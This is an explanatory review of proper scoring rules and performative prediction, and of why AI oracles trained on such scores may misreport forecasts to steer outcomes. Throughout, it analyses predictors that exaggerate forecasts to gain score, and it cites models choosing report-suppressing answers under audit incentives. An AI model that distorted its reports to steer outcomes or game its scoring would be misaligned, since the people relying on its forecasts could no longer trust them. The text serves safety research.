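# Proper scoring rules and performative prediction: eliciting honest predictions from AI systems

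## Scoring rules and predictions that change outcomes

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probabilities it stated and the outcome that occurred. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather forecasts, and AI developers use one, usually under another name, to train language models. Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes. This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A published warning of a bank run, for example, may lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it changes the probabilities of the outcomes it is about. Performative prediction has become important for AI safety because some researchers propose building advanced AI systems that only make predictions, which people would then act on.

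### How a proper score rewards honesty

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper about buying advice from a weatherman. The buyer pays according to the probabilities the weatherman stated and the weather that followed. The first problem is to find a payment rule that gets the weatherman to state the probabilities he actually believes.

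Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes will occur. The predictor reports a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and receives the score S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. If it believes q, its expected score is S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i). The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most newer work flips the sign and has the predictor minimise a penalty, which is equivalent.

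Two strictly proper rules come up often. The logarithmic score is S(p, i) = log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The usual loss in language-model pretraining is the negative of this score. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The quadratic score, equivalent to the one the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − ‖p‖², where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

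If the predictor believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, then ‖p‖² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It scores 0.82 if the event occurs and 0.02 if not, for an expected score of 0.58. If it reports 90% instead, it scores 0.98 if the event occurs but −0.62 if not, and its expected score falls to 0.50. Under a simpler rule, where the score is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, an honest report would have an expected score of 0.58 and a report of 100% would have 0.70, so the predictor would do better by claiming to be certain.

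A predictor that correctly believes an event has a 90% chance, and says so, earns 0.82 on average under the quadratic score. An equally honest and correct prediction of 70% earns 0.58 on average, because the event is harder to forecast.

Both facts come out of one function, G(p) = S(p, p), the expected score of an honest report. Gneiting and Raftery prove, sharpening earlier results by McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage, that under mild conditions a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (curved upwards like a bowl) and

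S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, write x for the probability of the event. Then G is x² + (1 − x)², a bowl with its lowest point, 0.5, at x = 50% and its rims at a height of 1. A report picks out the straight line that touches the bowl at the reported probability, and the expected score is the height of that line above the probability the predictor believes. The line that touches at 90% has height 0.82 there and slope 1.6, so at 70% it has come down by 0.32, to 0.50. The bowl itself stands at 0.58. Since a bowl lies above every line that touches it from below, no report can beat the one that touches at the belief itself.

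Misreporting lowers the expected score by the gap between the bowl and the line. For the quadratic score, this gap is ‖p − q‖², here 0.08. The bowl rises towards its rim because expected scores are higher for more predictable events. This does no harm as long as the predictor can't affect how predictable the event is. A predictor that can influence the outcome has some control over this, so a proper score can reward it for misreporting.

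### Forecasts that move their own target

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper stipulates that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. The theory needs this assumption, but most later work makes it without saying so.

The assumption that predictions don't affect outcomes fails in ordinary settings. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because its model rates the applicant as likely to default. The higher payments can then cause the default. A model that predicts a patient's death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Predictions of hospital readmission tend to make readmission less likely, since a high-risk rating can trigger follow-up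 care.

Long before machine learning existed, economists debated whether a forecast can be accurate if publishing it changes the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle account for this effect and publish a forecast that comes true.

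*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the modern treatment of scoring rules for predictions that change outcomes. It adds a *response function* f to the standard set-up. If the predictor announces p, the outcome probabilities become f(p), so the expected score is S(p, f(p)). The predictor knows f, but the *principal*, the person or institution that asks for the prediction and acts on it, does not. A *fixed point* is a prediction with f(p) = p, which is still accurate after the predictor announces it.

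Their example is a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability x that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

x − 1.5 (x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so if the newspaper prints one of these forecasts, the chance of a run will equal it. Any other forecast will differ from the resulting chance. For example, printing 30% makes the chance 24.6%, and printing 70% makes it 71.8%. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the latest chance, the forecast would move towards 10% if it started below 60%, and towards 90% if it started above.

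By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, f has a fixed point if it is continuous. With two outcomes, the graph of the outcome probability against the announced probability is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. By Banach's theorem, the fixed point is unique if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. This constant is an upper limit on the *influence slope*, the rate at which outcome probabilities change with the prediction. If it is below 1, a ten-point change in the announced probability always shifts the outcome probability by less than ten points. The bank run doesn't meet this condition, because the slope around 60% is about 1.2.

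Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues imagine policy makers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Cases are certain to be few with distancing and many without it. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because a forecast above one half leads to distancing and few cases, while any other forecast leads to no distancing and many cases.

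### Models that change their own data

Most machine-learning models make many predictions from one set of parameters, and the deployed model as a whole shifts the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the current field by formalizing this. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model is judged by its average loss on that distribution. The paper distinguishes two senses in which a model can be best. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data it produces. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss when all models are judged on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

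Their biased coin example shows how the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the real probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the real probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the real probability is only 77%. Its average loss is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its overconfidence moves the real probability further from ½, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

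Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, moving the data to where the loss is smaller. On the data that the stable coin model produces, the overconfident model has a loss 0.007 higher than the stable model's. But the overconfident model also shifts the data, which lowers its loss by 0.011 and leaves it 0.004 below the stable model's.

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In the coin example, start at θ = 0 and refit after each deployment: θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and closes in on the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove when this happens in general. Their condition involves three quantities:

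- the sensitivity ε, defined so that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ (the distance is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other);
- the curvature γ, meaning that the loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, so that it bends upwards at least as fast as a parabola with second derivative γ;
- the smoothness β, which caps how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data point change.

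If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. Every assumption is needed, since retraining can fail to converge if any one of them is missing. In one toy case, the outcome is 0 when θ is above ½ and 1 when it is below, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

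Convergence leads to a stable model, which is not necessarily the model with the lowest loss. The two models are close when the predictions have a weak influence on outcomes, because their parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data point.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated credit market. They fitted a logistic regression to a class-balanced subset of a public credit-scoring dataset to predict default. Applicants then adjusted the features they could manipulate, such as the number of open credit lines, by an amount proportional to ε and to the model's weights. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Updating the model by a single gradient step per round gave the same pattern more slowly. The simulation tests the convergence theory under a response rule that the researchers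 wrote themselves. It also differs from the bank run because applicants changed only their features, not whether they defaulted.

If a forecaster may report any probabilities and faces a strictly proper score, its best report with f(p) held fixed is f(p) itself. A prediction p is therefore stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p.

### Oracle AI and the standard of honesty

An *oracle AI* is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Such a system might be safe even if it were far more capable than people, because it would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue for a design of this kind in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and want to use it for forecasting, scientific work and checking other AI systems. But people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so the answers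 have effects even if the oracle does nothing else. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. If developers train an oracle on a proper score, whether the score still favours honesty when answers can change outcomes is a practical safety question.

When a prediction can influence the outcome, the instruction "report your belief" is ambiguous because the belief depends on the report. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define an honest prediction as a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the predictor believes given that it has made that prediction. They chose this definition because readers can plan around a fixed point. If p and f(p) could be far apart, a reader who saw a probability of 30% would learn almost nothing about the actual risk.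 Because the definition concerns belief, a badly informed predictor can be honest and still be wrong.

Accuracy alone is a fairly weak standard of honesty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that social events can always be predicted accurately, in a suitable statistical sense, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Bengio and colleagues also require an honest predictor to be non-strategic, meaning that no preference about the effects of its answers influences what it answers.

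The difference appears when there are several fixed points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle about her startup's chance of success. Investors will read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The oracle's choice among these numbers therefore affects her company's prospects, but her question provides no basis for that choice. The quadratic score is a poor basis for it too. In the bank-run example, an honest 10% and an honest 90% both earn 0.82 on average, so the score is the same for a calm bank and a collapsing one.

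## Why maximising a proper score leads to misreporting, and by how much

Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Potential backers read the forecast, and a higher number encourages them to contribute. If the system announces the probability x, the chance of success becomes

f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4 (x − 0.6).

The influence slope is 0.4, so raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of success by four points. The only fixed point is 60%, so an honest system would announce 60% and be right. But the system gets a higher expected quadratic score by announcing 80%, even though the chance of success is then only 68%.

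| Announced | Resulting chance | Score for a correct forecast of that chance | Cost of the mismatch | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

Announcing 80% instead of 60% raises the actual chance of success to 68%. This makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the expected score by 0.045. But the announcement overstates the chance by twelve points, which lowers the expected score by 0.029, leaving a net gain of 0.016. Above 80%, the penalty for overstating grows faster than the gain from predictability.

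### The two terms of the gradient

The exact optimum comes from the formula S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p), where G is the bowl of honest scores and g is its slope. With two outcomes, putting f(x) in place of q and differentiating with respect to x gives

g′(x)(f(x) − x) + f′(x) g(x).

Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same expression for any number of outcomes. The first term rewards accuracy by pulling the report towards the probability that results from it. The second term rewards influence by pulling the report in the direction that moves the outcome probabilities up the side of the bowl.

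For the quadratic score, g(x) = 4x − 2 and g′(x) = 4. At the honest report of 60%, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A slight exaggeration therefore raises the expected score, because the loss from inaccuracy is almost zero at first while the gain from influence begins immediately. The two terms sum to 0.64 − 0.8x, which is zero at x = 80%.

If the influence slope is 0.2 instead, the sum is 1.52 − 2.4x. The best report is then about 63.3% and the resulting chance about 60.7%, so halving the influence cuts the error from 12 points to under 3. The best report rises to 100% once the slope reaches about 0.44, only slightly above the original 0.4.

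The logarithmic score, which language-model pretraining uses, has the same problem in a milder form. With a slope of 0.4, the report that maximises the expected score is about 73%, and the event then has about a 65% chance of happening.

The system in this example gains only from its score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies reporters that also benefit from how people act on the report, and finds that a reporter never reports less than it believes if a higher report never makes approval less likely.

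### Why no strictly proper score avoids this

Oesterheld and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies to every strictly proper score and every prediction p* that gives each outcome a probability above zero. For each such score and prediction, there is a response function with an influence slope below 1 whose only fixed point is p*, but under which some other report scores higher than p*.

The proof starts with the case f(p) = p, where every forecast comes true and every report is therefore honest. Because the expected score of an honest report is strictly convex, some report p′ scores higher than p*. The proof then shifts f slightly towards p*, so that p* becomes the only fixed point. The expected score of p′ changes continuously with f, so p′ still scores higher if the shift is small enough.

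This covers cases where the gradient doesn't reveal the incentive to misreport. If the fixed point is 50% and the slope is 0.6, both terms of the gradient are zero at the honest report of 50%. But that report has the lowest expected score, 0.5, while reporting either 0% or 100% has an expected score of 0.6. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result, which holds even for forecasts conditional on information that screens the outcome off from the forecast.

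Proposition 1 does not show whether such response functions are rare. Theorem 2 shows that, under certain conditions, if f is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no interior prediction (one that gives every outcome a probability above zero) is both optimal and a fixed point. The main condition is that the value and slope of f at each point have a bounded joint density, so no exact combination of the two has a positive probability. A Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing random smooth curves, meets this condition.

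With two outcomes, the accuracy term is zero at a fixed point, so the influence term must also be zero if the report is optimal. That requires either f′(x) = 0, where a small change in the forecast has no effect, or g(x) = 0, which happens only where the expected score for an honest forecast is lowest. A randomly chosen f has zero probability of having a fixed point at exactly such a point.

The theorem excludes questions where the forecast has no influence, and honesty remains optimal for those. It also doesn't show how large the misreporting is, which might be only a millionth of a point when the forecast has very little influence.

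### How large the error can be

At an interior optimum with two outcomes, the accuracy and influence terms cancel, so x − f(x) = f′(x) g(x)/g′(x). Theorem 3 extends this to more outcomes as an upper bound on the error of an optimal report p:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖ / γₚ.

Here ‖Df(p)‖ is the influence slope at p, ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of the bowl, and γₚ is the bowl's curvature in the direction where it curves least. In the crowdfunding example, the bound is 0.4 × 1.2/4 = 0.12, which equals the gap between 80% and 68%.

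With two outcomes, the error under the quadratic score is at most half the influence slope, because no report can be more than 50 percentage points from 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope.

By Theorem 4, if the slope never exceeds L and L is below 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the example, this bound is 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, which again equals the actual distance.

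As L approaches 1, this second bound stops being useful, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score gives a useful one. In one of their illustrations, the event has a 2.4% chance if the predictor announces 0%. The chance rises with a slope of 0.97 as the announced probability increases, reaches 80% when the predictor announces 80%, and stays at 80% for higher announcements. The only fixed point is 80%, where the expected quadratic score is 0.68, but announcing 0% gives an expected score of 0.952. Someone who compared the 0% forecasts with the outcomes would find an error of only 2.4 points, although the forecast had lowered the chance of the event from 80% to 2.4%.

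### Scoring rules built to limit misreporting

The principal can shrink the error bound by choosing a bowl that is sharply curved everywhere compared with its steepness. With two outcomes, an exponential bowl does this. If g(x) = e^(Kx), then g(x)/g′(x) is 1/K at every probability, so the error is at most L/K. Theorem 5 uses this idea to show that a principal who knows a limit on the influence slope can make the error as small as they like. With K = 40, the best report in the crowdfunding example drops to 61.7%, and the resulting chance is 60.7%.

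However, the stakes become very uneven. With K = 40, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

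Theorem 6 shows that every proper score with this guarantee has the same defect, a ratio between the highest and lowest stakes that grows exponentially in 1/ε. To keep the error below ε, the slope of the bowl has to grow by at least a certain proportion with each small step, which makes its growth exponential. The defect remains even if the principal cares only about probabilities between 25% and 75%.

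Theorem 7 shows that with three outcomes, for any influence slope, there is some level of error that no proper score can rule out, even with extreme stakes. The possible predictions now fill a triangle, and the bowl has contour lines along which the expected score of an honest report stays the same. The bowl can curve sharply along a contour, relative to its steepness, only if the contour itself bends sharply. But a contour that encloses a sizeable part of the triangle must bend gently somewhere. The proof finds a gentle stretch and constructs a response function under which moving the report along it shifts the outcome probabilities in the direction in which the bowl rises fastest. Because the bowl curves little along this stretch relative to its steepness, the predictor loses less by misreporting than it gains from the shift in probabilities.

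The proof shows that only a small error is unavoidable. When influence is weak, this error is about 0.013 times the slope, measured as Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared gaps across outcomes). With three outcomes, the quadratic score guarantees an error of at most 0.82 times the slope. The theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule, but one much better than the quadratic may exist.

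An earlier approach was to add a separate penalty for lying. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) combines scores with audits that are more likely to expose a misreport the further it is from the true probability. One of its models uses the same straight-line response as the crowdfunding example. If the expected penalty is twice the squared gap between the report and 60%, the best report falls from 80% to 63.3%. No finite multiple of this squared gap brings the best report down to 60%, because the marginal penalty and the accuracy term are both zero at the honest report, while the influence term is still positive.

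In Chan's other model, a near-certain forecast moves the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect an easy win. The predictor then understates its confidence instead of exaggerating it. So a principal who doesn't know the response function can't correct the forecasts by moving them all in one direction.

Chan proposes paying the predictor a constant amount, so that it gains nothing by influencing the outcome, and relying on the audit alone. This works in the model, but it assumes that forecasts further from the truth are more likely to be exposed. A wrong forecast may look just as plausible as the right one. A court can subpoena a bank's documents to find out what its forecasters believed, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose a comparable penalty on an algorithm.

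### What the simulations found

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed optimal reports numerically for two outcomes, using straight-line response functions with slopes between 0 and 1 and varying the position of the fixed point. The theoretical limits were exact for slopes up to 0.5, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score. In the crowdfunding example, moving the fixed point from 60% to 66.7% is enough to reach the limit. The optimal report is then 100% and the resulting chance is 80%, an error of 20 points.

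At slopes above 0.5, the largest error shrinks again because the report can't go below 0% or above 100%, and the outcome follows it more closely. With the fixed point at 60% and a slope of 0.9, the system reports 100% and the event has a 96% chance. This forecast is more accurate than the one at a slope of 0.4, but it moves the event's probability much further from 60%.

The five-outcome experiment used 1,000 random linear response functions and the quadratic scoring rule. Runs that took longer than two minutes were stopped, which excluded 52 and left 948. The mean error was 0.100 in Euclidean distance, and half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.100 corresponds to about 7 points in a two-outcome forecast, compared with 12 points, or 0.17, in the crowdfunding example. The mean distance to the fixed point was 0.152.

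The bound based on the influence slope was loose here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this distance predicted the error better than the slope did (a correlation of 0.41, against 0.31).

These models show that errors of several points don't require a strange response function. But we can't infer from them how common such errors would be, because the researchers chose the slopes and random matrices without measuring any real audience. If the influence slope in the crowdfunding example were 0.004 instead of 0.4, the error would be 0.04 points. Real responses may also have thresholds, which a straight line leaves out. And the simulated predictor optimises against the exact response function, which a trained model may not do.

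### Which fixed point the score favours

When there are several fixed points, the score influences which one a predictor restricted to honest reports chooses. The expected score of an honest report is a convex function of the reported probabilities, so a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points has a lower expected score than at least one of them. With two outcomes, the highest-scoring honest report is therefore always the lowest or the highest fixed point.

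In the bank-run example, this rules out the fixed point at 60% and leaves those at 10% and 90%, which tie under the quadratic score. The tie disappears if the predictor is free to misreport. It then maximizes its score by announcing a 100% chance of a run, which makes a run 94.6% likely and earns 0.892. Its best report near the 10% fixed point is about 3%, which earns 0.844.

The exponential score keeps reports close to fixed points, but it rewards some fixed points much more than others. Its bowl rises all the way from 0% to 100%, so the highest fixed point, here a 90% chance of a run, scores best. If the designer had defined the event as "no run", the calm bank would have scored best under the same formula. A principal could try to use this to steer towards good outcomes, but would have to know in advance which outcome is good for every question. The predictor would then also have an incentive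 to bring an outcome about, which the principal hoped to avoid by building a system that only makes predictions.

Accurate predictions can also have the worst possible score. A predictor's *performative risk* is its average loss on the outcomes it brings about, and a performatively optimal predictor minimizes this risk. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes low performative risk as what the people who deploy a model usually want, and stability as an easier substitute. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that methods for finding stable models can converge on the model with the highest performative risk. For example, with a slope of 0.6, repeated retraining leads to the 50% fixed point, which is the report with the worst score.

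Perdomo proves a version for calibrated predictors, whose forecasts match how often the event occurs. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one percentage point below it otherwise, so no single forecast equals the chance it produces. But a predictor that randomly alternates between 50% and a very slightly higher number is right on average, and no test that varies continuously with the forecast can detect a meaningful error. Its performative risk under squared loss is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example, whereas always announcing 0% or always announcing 100% has a risk of 0.01.

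The example depends on a sudden jump in the response at 50% and on a predictor that randomizes. It also shows that performative risk has little to do with human welfare. If the event is a war, announcing 0% makes it very unlikely and announcing 100% makes it almost certain, yet the two forecasts have the same performative risk.

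## Training and prompting predictors to disregard their own influence

A predictor that maximises its expected score misreports because the gradient of that score has an influence term as well as an accuracy term. A training procedure can leave out the influence term by treating the current outcome probability f(p) as a fixed number at each step and changing p to score better against it. Programmers do this with a *stop-gradient*, which leaves a value unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing derivatives.

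In a 2023 essay, Treutlein and Hudson show that only the accuracy term, g′(x)(f(x) − x), then remains. Where g′(x) is not zero, this term is zero only at a fixed point, where f(x) = x, so the predictor stops changing only when its prediction is honest. They also describe the procedure as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses the prediction p that scores best given a belief q, and the other sets q to f(p). The game is in equilibrium only at a fixed point. But if the first part accounts for the second's response when choosing p, it again predicts 80% in the crowdfunding example.

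### Where the updates lead

Repeated retraining also holds the outcome probability fixed, but takes larger steps. If a developer starts the crowdfunding forecast at 80% and replaces it each round with the chance it produced, the next forecasts are 68%, 63.2% and 61.3%, and they approach 60%. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two rounds are enough to calculate the end point if the outcome probability is a linear function of the forecast. Here the first change is 12 points and the second is 4.8, so each change is 0.4 times the one before. The changes add up to 12/(1 − 0.4) = 20 points, which takes the forecast from 80% to 60%.

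Retraining can fail when forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose drivers avoid a road if an app predicts a traffic jam there. The chance of a jam is 50% if the app announces 50%, and falls by 15 points for every ten points added to the forecast. A forecast of 60% makes the chance 35%. Retraining the app to announce 35% raises the chance to 72.5%, and after a few more rounds the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. If the developer instead moves the forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest chance, it goes from 60% to 55%, then 52.5%, and approaches 50%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small gradient steps converge from nearby starting points if the influence slope at the fixed point is below 1, even if it is steeply negative, whereas retraining requires a slope between −1 and 1.

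Strong self-reinforcing influence is harder to deal with. Hardt's example is a video platform that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time. Suppose each additional predicted minute adds two minutes of actual watch time, on top of an amount that depends on the video's quality. Retraining then makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge, however strong the influence is. With a penalty of four times the squared prediction, the predictions rank the videos correctly by quality, but they are not honest, because each is only a fifth of the actual watch time.

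When there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one the updates reach. The bank-run forecast could therefore settle on 90%, which is honest but bad for the bank. Treutlein and Hudson still think this is safer than a predictor that picks the fixed point with the best score, because nothing is optimising which fixed point is reached. They consider it safest to ask only about things the predictor can't influence.

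### Whether ordinary training produces such a predictor

Ordinary supervised training scores a prediction against an outcome that has already occurred, then computes how the score would change if the prediction were slightly different. This calculation treats the outcome as fixed, so the average update is the accuracy term even if the prediction influenced the outcome.

Many forms of reinforcement learning, such as policy-gradient methods, instead try out various predictions and make those that earn high scores more common. If a forecaster announces 60% for some crowdfunding campaigns and 80% for others like them, the average scores are 0.520 and 0.536, so this training favours 80%. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a developer can accidentally bring the influence term back. For example, a developer who searches over training settings and keeps the one with the highest total score will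 favour settings that produce influential predictors.

Developers usually pretrain language models on historical text, which the model's own predictions can't have affected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that such data give a model no incentive to account for its own influence, because doing so never improves a prediction. But the data don't penalise accounting for it either, because they contain no cases where the model's prediction should have changed the outcome and didn't. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that maximises its score by any available means would therefore do equally well in training. They would differ only once people started acting on their answers, so whether a trained model disregards its influence depends on how it generalises.

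Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) that an honest model and a score-maximising one both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising one must then work out what to report. This extra calculation gains nothing in training, so a training process that favours simple solutions should favour truthful reporting. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that the training text probably includes people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, which a model could learn to imitate.

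Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without any gradient passing through the effects of its predictions:

- The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Some other selection process may favour influential models. In population-based training, developers train many models and copy the most successful. Competition between companies could have a similar effect.
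- A model trained only on historical data may generalise this way once it knows that it can affect outcomes.
- Developers may build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradient updates.

The second of these doesn't require the model to represent its own influence. Suppose two companies sell crowdfunding forecasts and one company's model happens to exaggerate. That company will have the better average score, and customers who compare track records will choose it.

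### Language models trained to forecast

Developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with a form of the quadratic score as its reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with such a score matched the accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated.

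*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting samples and 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On open-ended questions, a model trained on a proper score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

A forecast can't affect an event that has already resolved, so reinforcement learning on such events does no more than pretraining to determine whether a predictor will disregard its own influence. It could still strengthen a habit of searching for high-scoring answers, the first item on Hudson's list.

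*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to a setting where influence could increase an agent's reward. Its agents forecast real events that have not yet been resolved and receive a reward once the outcome is known. The researchers trained an agent for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and the forecasts improved. If people acted on such an agent's forecasts, its rewards would depend partly on its influence.

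Whether this would teach it to exaggerate depends on how the training compares forecasts. *FutureWorld* uses a method that scores several forecasts of one question against the same outcome and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Suppose the developers publish one forecast from each group, and in the crowdfunding example they publish 80%, which raises the chance of success to 68%. An unpublished forecast of 60% in the same group then has an expected score of 0.552, against 0.536 for the published one. Both are scored against the same, more predictable outcome, so the comparison still favours accuracy. A method that compared forecasts across different campaigns would favour publishing 80%.

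A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment on whether language models choose forecasts for their effects. The nearest evidence concerns explanations. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers told language models how an auditor would check their reports and offered them a menu that included a truthful report and one that suppressed everything. When the menu showed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, which was the suppressing report under one audit policy and the truthful report under another. When the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often.

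These models followed an incentive when it was spelled out for them, but were much less reliable at finding it themselves. A language model might therefore exaggerate a forecast if its prompt listed the expected scores, but miss the opportunity otherwise. This is only weak evidence that more capable models would miss it too. Researchers could easily design a direct test in which they describe the crowdfunding response to a model, tell it how they will score its forecast, and see whether it announces 60% or 80%.

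### Asking about worlds that the prediction can't affect

Even if developers can't control how a model generalises, they can choose what to ask it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of observations, like a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "cameras" are the process that collects its training text. A prompt supplies some observations, and the model predicts what would come next in a world where those observations had been made.

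A prompt can specify only what someone observes, not what is true. If it contains the title of a report that solves a scientific problem, the model predicts the text of a report presented as solving it, and the solution may be wrong. The model also has to infer what led to the observation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that learning someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was there yesterday. This inference can cause problems when the prompt describes something improbable, because the model may infer an unwelcome explanation.

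Their main example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its answers. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. People may act on such a prediction even when they dislike the outcome, because each shareholder is better off selling before the others do, even if all of them would prefer the price to stay up. And if people follow only predictions that appeal to them, the model has an incentive to find futures that look good, whether or not they are good.

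Hubinger and colleagues first consider asking a model to predict what would happen in a world where nobody reads its prediction. They object that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange has happened in that world, such as a deceptive AI system taking over, and predict what that system would do.

People can do better by committing in advance to leave the prediction unread whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt can then ask about a world where that number came up. This is closely related to the *counterfactual oracle* that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes how to train one. The developers hide a small, randomly chosen share of the predictions until the outcomes are known, and update the model only on those. Since nobody reads the hidden predictions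 in time for them to affect the outcomes, a proper score rewards honesty.

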